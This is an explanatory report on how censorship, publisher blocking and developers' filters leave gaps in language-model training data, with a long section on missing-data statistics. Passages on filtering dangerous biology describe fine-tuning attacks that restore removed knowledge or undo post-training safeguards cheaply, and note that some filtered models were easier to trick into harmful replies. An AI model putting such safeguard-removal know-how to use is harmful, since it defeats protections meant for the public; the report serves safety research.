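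Volunteers and libraries saved much of the deleted material. The administration took down a tool for finding the communities that suffer most from pollution and climate change, and three days later a coalition of environmental groups put a working copy online. Harvard's law library keeps a mirror of data.gov, and GovScape lets users search more than 10 million government PDFs, according to the University at Buffalo Libraries' *Government Information Data Rescue*. A developer can add these copies to a corpus, but a crawler that visits only the official sites will miss them.

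If the government stops collecting a data series, the old figures may survive in many places, but there will be no new ones to archive. Gretchen Gehrke, a co-founder of a group that tracks federal environmental websites, said that "little nonprofits are not going to be sending up a satellite". NOAA stopped updating its database of weather disasters that cost a billion dollars or more, and the administration proposed closing the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which has collected atmospheric data since 1958.

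### The Justice Department's deleted pages

The removals continued in May 2026, when the Justice Department began deleting pages about the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and the prosecutions that followed. It made no formal announcement, but after a *Washington Post* reporter noticed, the department said it was proud to be removing "partisan propaganda" from its website. Researchers usually have to infer the motive for a deletion, but this statement shows that the department removed the pages because of their content.

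The legal publication Lawfare then rebuilt most of the deleted collection. In *The Justice Department Erases History; Lawfare Restores It*, McBrien, Feinberg and Wittes (2026) describe using Anthropic's Claude to write programs that searched the index of the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, for addresses on the relevant Justice Department and FBI sites. The programs used keywords to select 6,055 pages related to 6 January, then looked for the best copy of each from before the deletion.

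Deleted pages were hard to identify because not all of them returned a "not found" error. Many addresses still loaded normally but gave an empty page of 2.6 kilobytes, so a program that looked only for errors would have reported them as intact. The Wayback Machine had saved some of these empty pages too, so the programs gave priority to the largest version from before the deletion, rather than the most recent one.

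Lawfare recovered 5,769 pages, or 95.3% of its list.

| Type of page | Recovered |
|---|---|
| FBI "Wanted" pages for suspects | 4,163 |
| Press releases on defendants from the US attorney in Washington | 1,144 |
| Pages from the database of Capitol cases | 387 |
| Other press releases from the Justice Department and FBI | 75 |

Nearly three-quarters of the recovered pages are "Wanted" notices, which the FBI might eventually have taken down anyway. The press releases are probably the greater loss for a language model. Court records still document the cases, but McBrien and colleagues point out that the department's pages summarised the evidence in ordinary language. They checked only a sample of the recovered pages by hand, but each page links to the snapshot it came from, so readers can check the rest.

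Lawfare could not recover the other 286 pages, but it published their addresses in a separate file. Researchers rarely have such a precise record of which documents are missing. They could use it to ask defendants, lawyers or journalists whether they kept copies.

Even so, 286 is best read as a minimum. McBrien and colleagues explain that the Internet Archive never crawled these pages between 2021 and 2025. But the list came from the Archive's index of pages it had captured at some time, so the Archive presumably reached the 286 only later, perhaps when they were already empty. The list would leave out any page that the Archive never captured or that didn't match the keywords. Lawfare recovered 95.3% of the known pages, but its share of all deleted pages could be lower.

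### Publishers who block AI crawlers

Publishers also keep text out of training data on purpose, usually for commercial reasons. A newspaper may want AI companies to pay for its articles, or may fear that people who get the news from a chatbot will stop visiting its site. It can disallow specific AI crawlers in its robots.txt file while still allowing those of search engines. Compliance with the file is voluntary in many places, so some site owners also set their servers to refuse AI crawlers' requests. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for millions of sites, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites.

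Chinese developers have an official reason to respect such refusals. Under the 2025 standard, reviewers sample 100 items that a developer collected itself, and none may come from a page whose owner had forbidden crawling.

When a publisher blocks crawlers, its articles stay in older crawls unless it also asks for their removal. A corpus might therefore include a newspaper's coverage of the 2016 US election but not of the 2026 midterms. The newspaper still has the missing articles and its readers can see them, so a developer can try to buy a licence. Wealthy companies can afford more licences than universities can, so the same block may leave a gap in one developer's corpus but not in another's.

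These gaps are also easier to detect than censorship, because anyone can read a newspaper's robots.txt file and see which crawlers the newspaper blocks. Their effect on the balance of a corpus is harder to judge. A state news agency that wants its version of events to circulate has little reason to block crawlers, and Ahmed and colleagues found nearly all the official Chinese sites they looked for in Common Crawl. If independent newspapers withdraw only because they want to be paid, while state media stay, the official share of the news in a corpus will rise.

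## What developers' own filters remove

Once a crawler has saved what censors and publishers left online, the developer decides how much of it to keep. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models to see how developers remove harmful text. They found eight approaches, including lists of banned words, lists of banned websites, and classifiers, which are small models trained to sort text into categories. Few reports give enough detail for anyone to repeat the filtering. The report on Google's Gemma models offers little more than the phrase "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and the reports on ten other models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mention no filter for harmful text.

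Since so few developers disclose their filters, Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven common ones themselves on English pages from Common Crawl.

### Word blocklists

A blocklist filter searches each text for forbidden words and removes it if it contains more matches than a set threshold allows. The best-studied list comes from the picture agency Shutterstock. Google researchers used it to clean C4, a corpus they made from Common Crawl and released in filtered and unfiltered versions. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list and removed every sentence with at least one match.

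Such a rule applies regardless of what a sentence means. The words that the Shutterstock list matched most often included "sex" and "nude", which also occur in medical advice and art history. The five most common matches for a second list, based on the hate speech database Hatebase, included "slave", "married to" and "dykes". Filtering on "slave" would remove many sentences about the Haitian Revolution, and "dykes" can be a slur, a name that some lesbians use for themselves, or a word for Dutch flood defences.

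Researchers have known about this side effect since at least 2021, when Dodge and colleagues audited C4 and found that its filtering was associated with a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, few developers have tried to correct the problem since. One exception is the team behind Dolma, an open corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, which checked how its toxicity classifier treated different English dialects.

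### Language identification

A language filter estimates how likely a page is to be in a given language, and the developer keeps the pages that score above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff for English is 0.9. A page of standard English might score 0.99, while a page that switches between English and Spanish might score 0.7. The developer would then discard both the English and the Spanish text on that page.

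Stranisci and Hardmeier cite a 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues, which found that language filters can also exclude people who write non-standard varieties of English. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that a filter favouring English may also shift the mix of topics. This is plausible, since a local event may get pages of coverage in the local language but only one paragraph in English.

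Language filters also let some foreign text through, because they usually score a whole page at once. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of French. Rathi and Radford recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that the model still picked up basic French.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores how closely a page resembles writing the developer considers good. OpenAI used this method for GPT-3, and Stranisci and Hardmeier reproduced it. They trained one classifier to tell 50,000 Wikipedia documents from 50,000 random web pages. For a second classifier, they replaced Wikipedia with OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes.

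The choice of good examples made a large difference. The Wikipedia classifier removed 15% of the test sentences, and the OpenWebText classifier removed 45%. A page can fail simply because it is written differently from most of the reference collection. For example, an eyewitness's rambling account of a protest might score lower than a state news agency's polished report of the same event. Ranking pages only against others on the same topic, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3, prevents one topic from losing all its pages, but the eyewitness's account would still be ranked against the agency's report.

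In this test, the quality filters increased the proportion of sentences that the harm filters had flagged, although some developers may hope that a quality filter will also remove abuse. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones.

### Toxicity and safety classifiers

A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that a text is abusive. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested Perspective, a Google service; profanity-check, an open-source program; and the fastText classifier that the Allen Institute used for Dolma. With Perspective and profanity-check, they removed every sentence that scored 0.8 or more, a cutoff in line with earlier research. With fastText, they removed every sentence it labelled as hate speech.

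All three classifiers removed less than 1% of the text, but they removed different sets of sentences. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and fastText 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText flagged. Two developers could therefore both report removing toxic text and end up with quite different gaps in their data.

A classifier that relies on tone can also mislabel a quotation as an insult or an unfamiliar dialect as rude. Frauen and colleagues list the loss of dialect text as a likely effect of toxicity filtering.

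Safety classifiers look for dangerous subjects, such as weapons or hacking, in text that may be politely worded. The boundaries of these subjects are often hard to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and lists cost, filtering errors, the many languages of the web and cultural bias as further obstacles. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak and a strict filter for removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model trained with the strict filter knew less biology, but it also lost more of its other knowledge.

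### Which people the harm filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier examined whether filters remove text about some groups more often than text about others. They used software to find people's names in five samples of Common Crawl's August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 English documents. They then matched the names to a database, built from Wikidata, that records the gender and origin of 10.8 million people. Their "post-colonial" category covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

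An average sample had 128,025 mentions of people in the database. The table gives the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
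| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| fastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality, OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically make women less visible in training data. The pattern is clear for the Shutterstock list, fastText and profanity-check, but not for Perspective, because it flagged only a few hundred sentences and the rates differ by two hundredths of a percentage point.

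The effect on the overall balance is also small. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering. At the published rates, the Shutterstock list would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText quality classifier, which removed far more text and a larger share of the mentions of men, would raise it to 24.7%. The scarcity of women in the corpus therefore comes much more from the unfiltered web than from any harm filter.

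The losses matter more within particular subjects. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was "pornographic actor", which was not one of the group's five most common occupations in the sample. Among post-colonial women, "model" was in the top five only in the removed sentences. The men's list was nearly the same in the removed sentences as in the whole sample. A developer filtering out pornography would want some of these removals, but the same rule also removes reporting on how that industry treats the women who work in it.

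This method can count only people well known enough to have a Wikidata entry and named in a text. It misses the removal of sentences about lesbians or migrant workers in general, the kind of loss Dodge and colleagues had warned about in C4.

### Removing dangerous biology

To find out what a model fails to learn when text is removed, researchers have to train the same model twice, with and without the text, because counting the removed sentences does not show this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless stand-ins such as general questions about virology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns.

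The filter had two stages. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects to form a blocklist. Any training document containing at least two of these terms then went to a classifier, which determined whether it was about one of those subjects. The slower classifier had to process only a small share of the pretraining documents, because 91.58% of them contained fewer than two blocklisted terms.

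O'Brien and colleagues also tried the blocklist alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter second stage. Adding the classifier reduced the share removed in the second stage to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the documents caught by the blocklist as harmless. These documents probably included ordinary articles about disease, since "pathogen" was one of the listed terms.

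O'Brien and colleagues had to fix the standard test before they could use it to measure the resulting gap. Always picking the longest answer would score 46% on its four-option multiple-choice questions. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version they never showed the options together. On this harder version the filtered models did no better than chance. Scores on unrelated subjects did not fall, although the researchers acknowledge that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

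The researchers also tried adding false information about the same subjects to hide the facts more thoroughly. This did not work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores. They suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering left a model no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent unfiltered model had about one 30th of the computing power. Token filtering also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. Both methods worked better as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved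 at medicine faster than the filtered ones.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Removing a skill seems to be harder than removing facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (its parameters) anyone can download. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from both the training corpus and its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, but kept the general coding material.

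Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which the model has to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still achieved five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3 that it would have achieved with the hacking data. Finding a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding as fixing one, so Moonshot had good reason to keep the material that teaches it.

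The effect may also have been modest because Moonshot removed the data late in training. Moonshot wrote on its Kimi website that K3.1 Pro is a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the new model started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed the data from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed hacking material from the start.

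### A model that stops in 1913

Filtering by date should be easier than filtering by subject, because a book printed in 1890 can't describe the First World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model built from English texts published between 1700 and 1913. Historians could use such a model to study how people of the time wrote and thought, without the influence of later events. Nearly 98% of its 54 billion tokens came from books in Harvard Library's collections.

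Scanned books carry traces of later owners, so the researchers removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors and stray web addresses. To keep modern knowledge out of post-training as well, they drew every example answer from a passage written before 1913 and allowed only words in that passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

They then asked the model about historical events from 1700 to 2025. One version correctly described and dated one of the 1,168 events after 1913. It showed some knowledge of seven when the researchers did not require the right year.

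Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks in their case studies, which concerned the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to dates in the library's catalogue. For a single book, the catalogue gives the year of printing, but for a journal or other series it may give the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore pass the filter if its series began before 1913. Such errors can affect any filter that relies on labels, including one that sorts pages by publisher or country.

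The low leakage rate may reflect the model's poor recall rather than an almost clean corpus. The same version of the model correctly described and dated only 6.2% of the events before 1913, which its corpus could include. A model that recalls so little of its training data would also fail to recall most of what leaked. Talkie-1930, a larger model built by another team with a cutoff of 1930, recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff, and Luo and colleagues note that it could also name the US president of 1936.

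### Facts that survive in hints

The leaks in the 1913 model came from text that stated the facts. A model can also work out a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues further trained a language model on only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the unnamed city was Paris and answer other questions about it, although no training document had identified it. The researchers found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns, but today's leading models are far more capable than those they tested.

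The risk that a model will infer removed material affects how developers should filter. Rathi and Radford considered letting a model read medical words in a sentence without training it to predict them. This keeps the rest of the sentence intelligible, but the model might still learn what the words mean from their use. They also tried replacing each medical word with a placeholder, which produced the reduction by a factor of 7,000.

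Later work on proteins shows how much a model can learn from related material. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so researchers can train a model on its sequence much as they would on a sentence. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained such models on data with all viral proteins removed and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins.

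The effect also varied greatly between viruses. On predicting the next missing piece of a sequence, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss. The unfiltered model had performed best on this family. In the mutation test, removing the data made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. A filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, so removing a lot of data may have little effect on a subject the model would have handled badly anyway.

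How far this applies to suppressed history is uncertain. A few distances are enough to locate a city, but surviving news reports might be consistent with many different death tolls for a protest. A model may therefore be able to infer that something happened on a certain date, but not the details.

### What removal guarantees

If a developer removes every copy of a text, the model cannot learn from it during training. This is a stronger barrier than teaching a model to refuse, because a clever question cannot draw out knowledge the model doesn't have. But anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on text they choose. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, and found that the models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had usually failed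 within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text also undid such safeguards, but it did not restore the missing biology to the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps still takes little computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing time, and restoring the viral knowledge of their own largest model cost at most $79. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting suitable text is harder, since the dataset and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. The barrier is therefore stronger when the removed text is hard to find outside the corpus.

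Developers can make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and interrupted normal training with steps that pushed the model to predict such text badly. An attacker trying to make the resulting one-billion-parameter model match an unfiltered one needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that models whose medical knowledge had been removed by token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than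 the unfiltered model, which fits the idea that facts and behaviour respond differently to filtering.

Removing material from the training data also doesn't stop a model from using the same information when a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract. A model with a search tool could presumably find such text if it is still online.

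## Why more data does not fill a gap made on purpose

Suppose that newspapers in one country published 1,000,000 articles about their government, half of them critical, and that a critical article has a 10% chance of reaching the training corpus while any other article has a 90% chance. About 50,000 critical articles and 450,000 others reach the corpus, so the critical share falls from 50% to 10%.

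Collecting more articles under the same censorship would not correct this. If the crawl grows to cover ten million published articles, the corpus will grow to five million and the critical share will stay at 10%. A better crawler could make the problem worse. If it found every uncritical article that the old one had missed, the original corpus would gain 50,000 articles and the critical share would fall to 9.1%.

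Statisticians faced this problem long before language models existed, mainly in surveys, where people who refuse to answer often differ from those who do. Much of their work concerns when an analyst can correct for the missing data and when no amount of data would be enough.

### Rubin's three categories

In *Inference and missing data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that caused data to go missing. To apply the idea to a corpus, give every document in the target record an inclusion indicator, R, which is 1 if the document reached the corpus and 0 if it did not. Let Y be the document's content, and let X be what the developer knows about every document, including the missing ones, such as its publisher or date. There are then three possibilities:

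- Missing completely at random (MCAR): the probability that R = 1 is the same for every document. For example, a disk fails and destroys a random tenth of a crawl.
- Missing at random (MAR): the probability depends on X, but not on Y once X is known. For example, a crawler skips most pages on sites that few others link to, but among sites with equally many links, it is no more likely to skip a critical page than any other.
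- Missing not at random (MNAR): the probability still depends on Y after taking X into account. For example, a censor reads a newspaper and deletes the critical articles, so two articles from the same paper on the same day have different chances of surviving.

The name "missing at random" is confusing, because the crawler in that example is not random. The term means that the developer can see what drives the loss. Rubin showed that analysts who use likelihood or Bayesian methods can ignore the process behind the loss if the data are MAR and the parameters of that process are distinct from those they want to estimate. If the data are MNAR, they generally have to work out what the censor was doing.

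Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019) applied the categories to text in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, which compares how well models predict the same sentences in different languages. If a translator skips a sentence because the original is difficult, the missing translation is MAR, since researchers can still read the original. If somebody deletes a finished translation because of how it reads, the missing translation is MNAR. To avoid the problem, they compared languages only on the 14% of passages from European Parliament debates that existed in all 21 languages. This is a sensible way to compare languages, but it can't recover what a deleted passage said.

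Whether data are missing at random (MAR) or missing not at random (MNAR) also depends on what the developer knows. Suppose a government deletes a random 80% of an opposition newspaper's archive and a random 10% of every other paper's. If the developer knows who published each article, the loss is MAR. Without the publishers' names, it is MNAR, because the opposition paper printed more criticism, so critical articles were more likely to be deleted.

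Recording more facts about each document and adjusting for them can introduce a bias that was not there before. Suppose the length of an article depends on its editor's politics and on the website's software. The politics also affect how critical the article is, and the software affects whether a crawler can save it. Across all articles, how critical an article is has no relation to whether it can be saved. But among articles of the same length, those on sites whose software produces long pages will tend to come from editors who prefer short ones, so how critical an article is becomes correlated with whether it can be saved.

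In *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that if any set of additional variables would make the data missing at random (MAR), it is usually enough to use the fully recorded variables that help cause either the content or its loss. In a Stockholm study of changes in sexual identity, their results indicated that income should be left out, and including it pushed the estimated effects towards zero.

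### Drawing the causes of a loss

A missingness graph is a diagram with a point for each variable, including R, and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The three examples differ in the arrows that lead to R. When a disk fails, no arrow leads to R. When a crawler skips poorly linked sites, an arrow runs from the number of links to R. When a censor deletes critical articles, an arrow runs from the content itself to R. Statisticians call this last pattern self-masking, because the content causes its own absence.

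A developer can't tell from the data alone which graph is right, and has to draw the arrows from knowledge of how the crawler or the censor works. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2019) question whether Rubin's categories are still useful, since anyone who can assign a problem to one of them already has an account of the causes and can ask directly what is recoverable.

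### When a quantity is recoverable

A quantity is recoverable if, given the graph, some method would get ever closer to the right answer as the incomplete data grew. Mohan and Pearl show how this works for MAR data. Let X be the kind of site an article is on, well linked or poorly linked, and let Y be whether the article is critical. For any two variables,

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) × P(X).

Among sites of the same kind, survival has nothing to do with content. The developer can therefore replace the critical share of all articles on that kind of site with the critical share of the survivors:

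P(X, Y) = P(Y | X, R = 1) × P(X).

The developer can now calculate every term on the right-hand side. Suppose 600 of 1,000 articles are on well-linked sites, where 20% are critical and 90% survive. The other 400 are on poorly linked sites, where 70% are critical and 30% survive. The corpus then has 540 articles from well-linked sites, of which 108 are critical, and 120 from poorly linked sites, of which 84 are critical, so 29% of the corpus is critical. Weighting the critical share of each surviving group by that group's original number of articles gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.40, the critical share of the original 1,000 articles.

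To do this, the developer needs to know the original counts, 600 articles of one kind and 400 of the other. The missing articles still have to appear on some list, even though nobody can read them.

If an article's content affects whether it survives, the surviving articles on a site don't represent the missing ones and can't be used to replace them. Two histories could have produced the corpus of newspaper articles described at the start. In one, 550,000 of the million articles were critical and a censor removed 500,000 of those. In the other, only 100,000 were critical, and a careless archive lost half of all articles regardless of content. Both leave 50,000 critical articles and 450,000 others, with 500,000 missing. Since the surviving data are identical, no calculation on them can show which history occurred.

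Mohan and Pearl prove that the full distribution is not recoverable in a case like this, "regardless of how large the sample or how clever the imputation". *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (Tian, 2016) gives the example of a salary survey that people with low incomes are less likely to answer. Even infinitely many responses would not reveal the true distribution of incomes.

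### What can rescue the estimate

Some questions can still be answered when data are MNAR. For example, if a censor removes critical articles regardless of where their authors live, the surviving critical articles show where critical authors tend to live.

This can help to recover the critical share itself. Suppose a library catalogue lists all million articles and says where each author lived, but not what the articles said. In the corpus, authors from the provinces wrote 60% of the critical articles and 20% of the others. According to the catalogue, they wrote 40% of all the articles. If c is the critical share of the target record, then

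0.6c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.4,

which gives c = 0.5. Mohan and Pearl use the same method to recover a distribution of incomes from people's work experience, which is known for everyone in their example.

Statisticians call a feature like the author's home a shadow variable. It must be related to the content, or the equation has no unique solution, and it must affect survival only through the content. Suppose the censor watches the provinces more closely, so that critical articles survive with probability 0.08 if they come from the provinces and 0.13 if they come from the capital. One in ten critical articles still survives overall, but provincial authors wrote only 48% of the surviving critical articles. The same calculation would then give a critical share of 71%, and the developer could not tell from that figure that it was wrong.

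A more reliable remedy is to find some of the missing documents. Mohan and Pearl describe researchers who lose contact with many study participants, then trace a random sample of them and record what happened. A developer with a list of the 500,000 missing articles could choose 400 at random and ask libraries or the authors for copies. About 90% of these would be critical, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Combining this figure with the one from the corpus gives an overall critical share of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 90% = 50%. Those 400 articles would improve this estimate more than the four and a half million that a larger crawl would add. But if the developer can find copies of only the milder articles in the sample, the original problem returns on a smaller scale.

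### What a developer can test

A developer can test some assumptions about why articles are missing. If the catalogue gives a date for every article and the missing ones cluster in one month, they are not missing completely at random (MCAR). But no test can establish that an article's content played no part in its removal, because that would require comparing the remaining articles with ones nobody can read.

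Mohan and Pearl show that MAR can be tested only if at least two variables have missing values. Suppose a censor leaves news reports online but cuts the number of dead from some and the commanding officer's name from others. The developer can take reports from the same day that still give the number of dead and check whether those with high numbers are more likely to lack the officer's name. If they are, the data are not MAR. If they aren't, the data may still be MNAR, because this kind of test can refute MAR but never confirm it.

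Even this test fails when the censor removes whole reports. The number and the name then disappear together, so there is nothing to compare.

### The data defect correlation

In *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, Meng (2018) gives an exact formula for the error that comes from treating incomplete data as if they were complete:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the average of Y among the included documents minus its average in the whole target record. The fraction of documents included is f, and σ is the standard deviation of Y in the target record. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a document's content and whether it was included.

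Kim and Wang (2018) derive the formula with ordinary algebra in *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference*. The error equals the covariance of Y and R divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between Y and R multiplied by their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this by f gives √((1 − f)/f).

For the newspaper articles, let Y be 1 if an article is critical and 0 if not. Half of the million articles survive, so f = 0.5 and the square root equals 1. Half are critical, so σ = 0.5. The error is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so ρ = −0.8. The developer can also calculate the correlation directly. If content and survival were unrelated, 25% of the million articles would be both critical and included. In fact 5% are, so the covariance is −0.2, and dividing by the two standard deviations of 0.5 gives −0.8 again.

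In *Six Statistical Senses*, Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) use ρ to calculate how large a simple random sample would be about as accurate:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Here that is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, so for estimating the critical share, 500,000 articles are only as informative as one or two chosen at random. Yet a developer who mistook the corpus for a random sample would report a critical share of 10% with a margin of error of 0.08 percentage points. With five million articles, the margin would shrink to 0.03 points while the true error stayed at 40 points. Meng calls this growing confidence in a wrong estimate the Big Data Paradox.

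A much weaker correlation can still make a large sample far less accurate. Surveys before the 2016 US presidential election reached about 2.3 million potential voters, roughly 1% of those eligible. Meng found a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support. By the same formula, these responses gave an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people who all answered truthfully.

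### Criticism of the correlation

The most detailed criticism of this measure comes from a dispute over COVID-19 surveys. Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook ran a survey that received about 250,000 responses a week in the United States and consistently overestimated how many people were vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues calculated in 2021 that it contained no more usable information than a random sample of 20 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped to run the survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that this was true only for estimating a population average.

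The survey's designers meant it to track changes and compare places. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did on 27 March 2021, one of its worst days. Similarly, if a censor removes the same share of critical articles in every province, the corpus can still show which province's newspapers were most critical.

Tracking changes works only if the bias stays roughly constant, which seems less likely under censorship than in a health survey. A government may censor more heavily just when criticism increases. If the number of critical articles doubles and each article's chance of surviving halves, the number in the corpus will stay about the same.

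Reinhart and Tibshirani also point out that ρ depends on the population as well as on the selection. If the same censor operated in a country where only 10% of articles are critical, the survival probabilities would still be 0.1 and 0.9, but ρ would be about −0.62 instead of −0.8. A developer therefore can't tell which of two countries has the stricter censor by comparing their correlations.

Finally, the formula assumes that the recorded data are true. Reinhart and Tibshirani imagine an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The estimate would be badly wrong even if the sample were perfectly random. Self-censorship has the same effect on a corpus. If a reporter writes that 30 people died but believes that 300 did, the article remains in the corpus, and no correction for missing documents will change the number.

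These objections limit how the correlation can be used, but they don't justify the estimate of 10%. The share of the original reporting that was critical is the kind of average the formula describes.

### Weighting the survivors

If the developer knows the survival probabilities, they can correct the average by weighting each surviving document by one divided by its survival probability. Each critical article then counts as 1/0.1 = 10 articles, and each of the others as 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The 50,000 critical articles count as 500,000, and the 450,000 others also count as 500,000, which restores the critical share to 50%.

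Kim and Wang also describe a way to get the same result by discarding data. The developer draws a smaller sample from the corpus, with each document's chance of selection proportional to its weight. In this example, the developer would keep all 50,000 critical articles and a random 50,000 of the others. This smaller corpus of 100,000 articles would give the right answer, which the original 500,000 did not.

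The survival probabilities are hard to find out. Kim and Wang estimate them from a separate random sample of the population that shows who also appears in the larger dataset. For example, if the large dataset covers everyone with a certain credit card, a survey can ask people whether they have the card. A developer could take a random sample of articles from a library's newspaper collection and check which of them are in the corpus. But Kim and Wang assume that survival depends only on characteristics recorded in the sample. If the sample records an article's date and publisher but not whether it was critical, the weights will not correct for the censor's removal of critical articles.

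Weighting also requires positivity, the condition that every kind of document has some chance of surviving. If critical articles had no chance, the corpus would contain none, and no weighting of the remaining articles could raise the critical share above zero.

A violation that affects only some of the critical articles is harder to notice. Suppose 100,000 critical articles accuse the head of state by name and never survive, while the other 400,000 each survive with probability 0.125. The corpus still has 50,000 critical articles. Applying the correct weight of 8 gives an estimate of 400,000 critical articles, or a 44% share. This share looks reasonable and is fairly close to the truth, even though the corpus contains no articles that accuse the head of state by name.

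When a whole region of the data is missing, researchers can make up for it only by assuming something about what it contains. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) covers such cases and relies on assumptions about how the data are distributed. Such assumptions may be reasonable for incomes, since probably few people earn slightly more than the highest recorded salary, but they are much less useful for working out whom a banned article accused.

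### When the survival probabilities are unknown

Analysts who don't know the survival probabilities have to make assumptions about them. A selection model describes the content and the chance of survival together. For example, a developer might assume that the chance of survival falls along a certain curve as articles become harsher, then fit that curve to the surviving text. Machine-learning researchers do something similar when they train a neural network to fill in missing values. *Missing Data in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that they often assume each value's absence depends only on the value itself, and that an overly flexible model of how values go missing can disrupt training.

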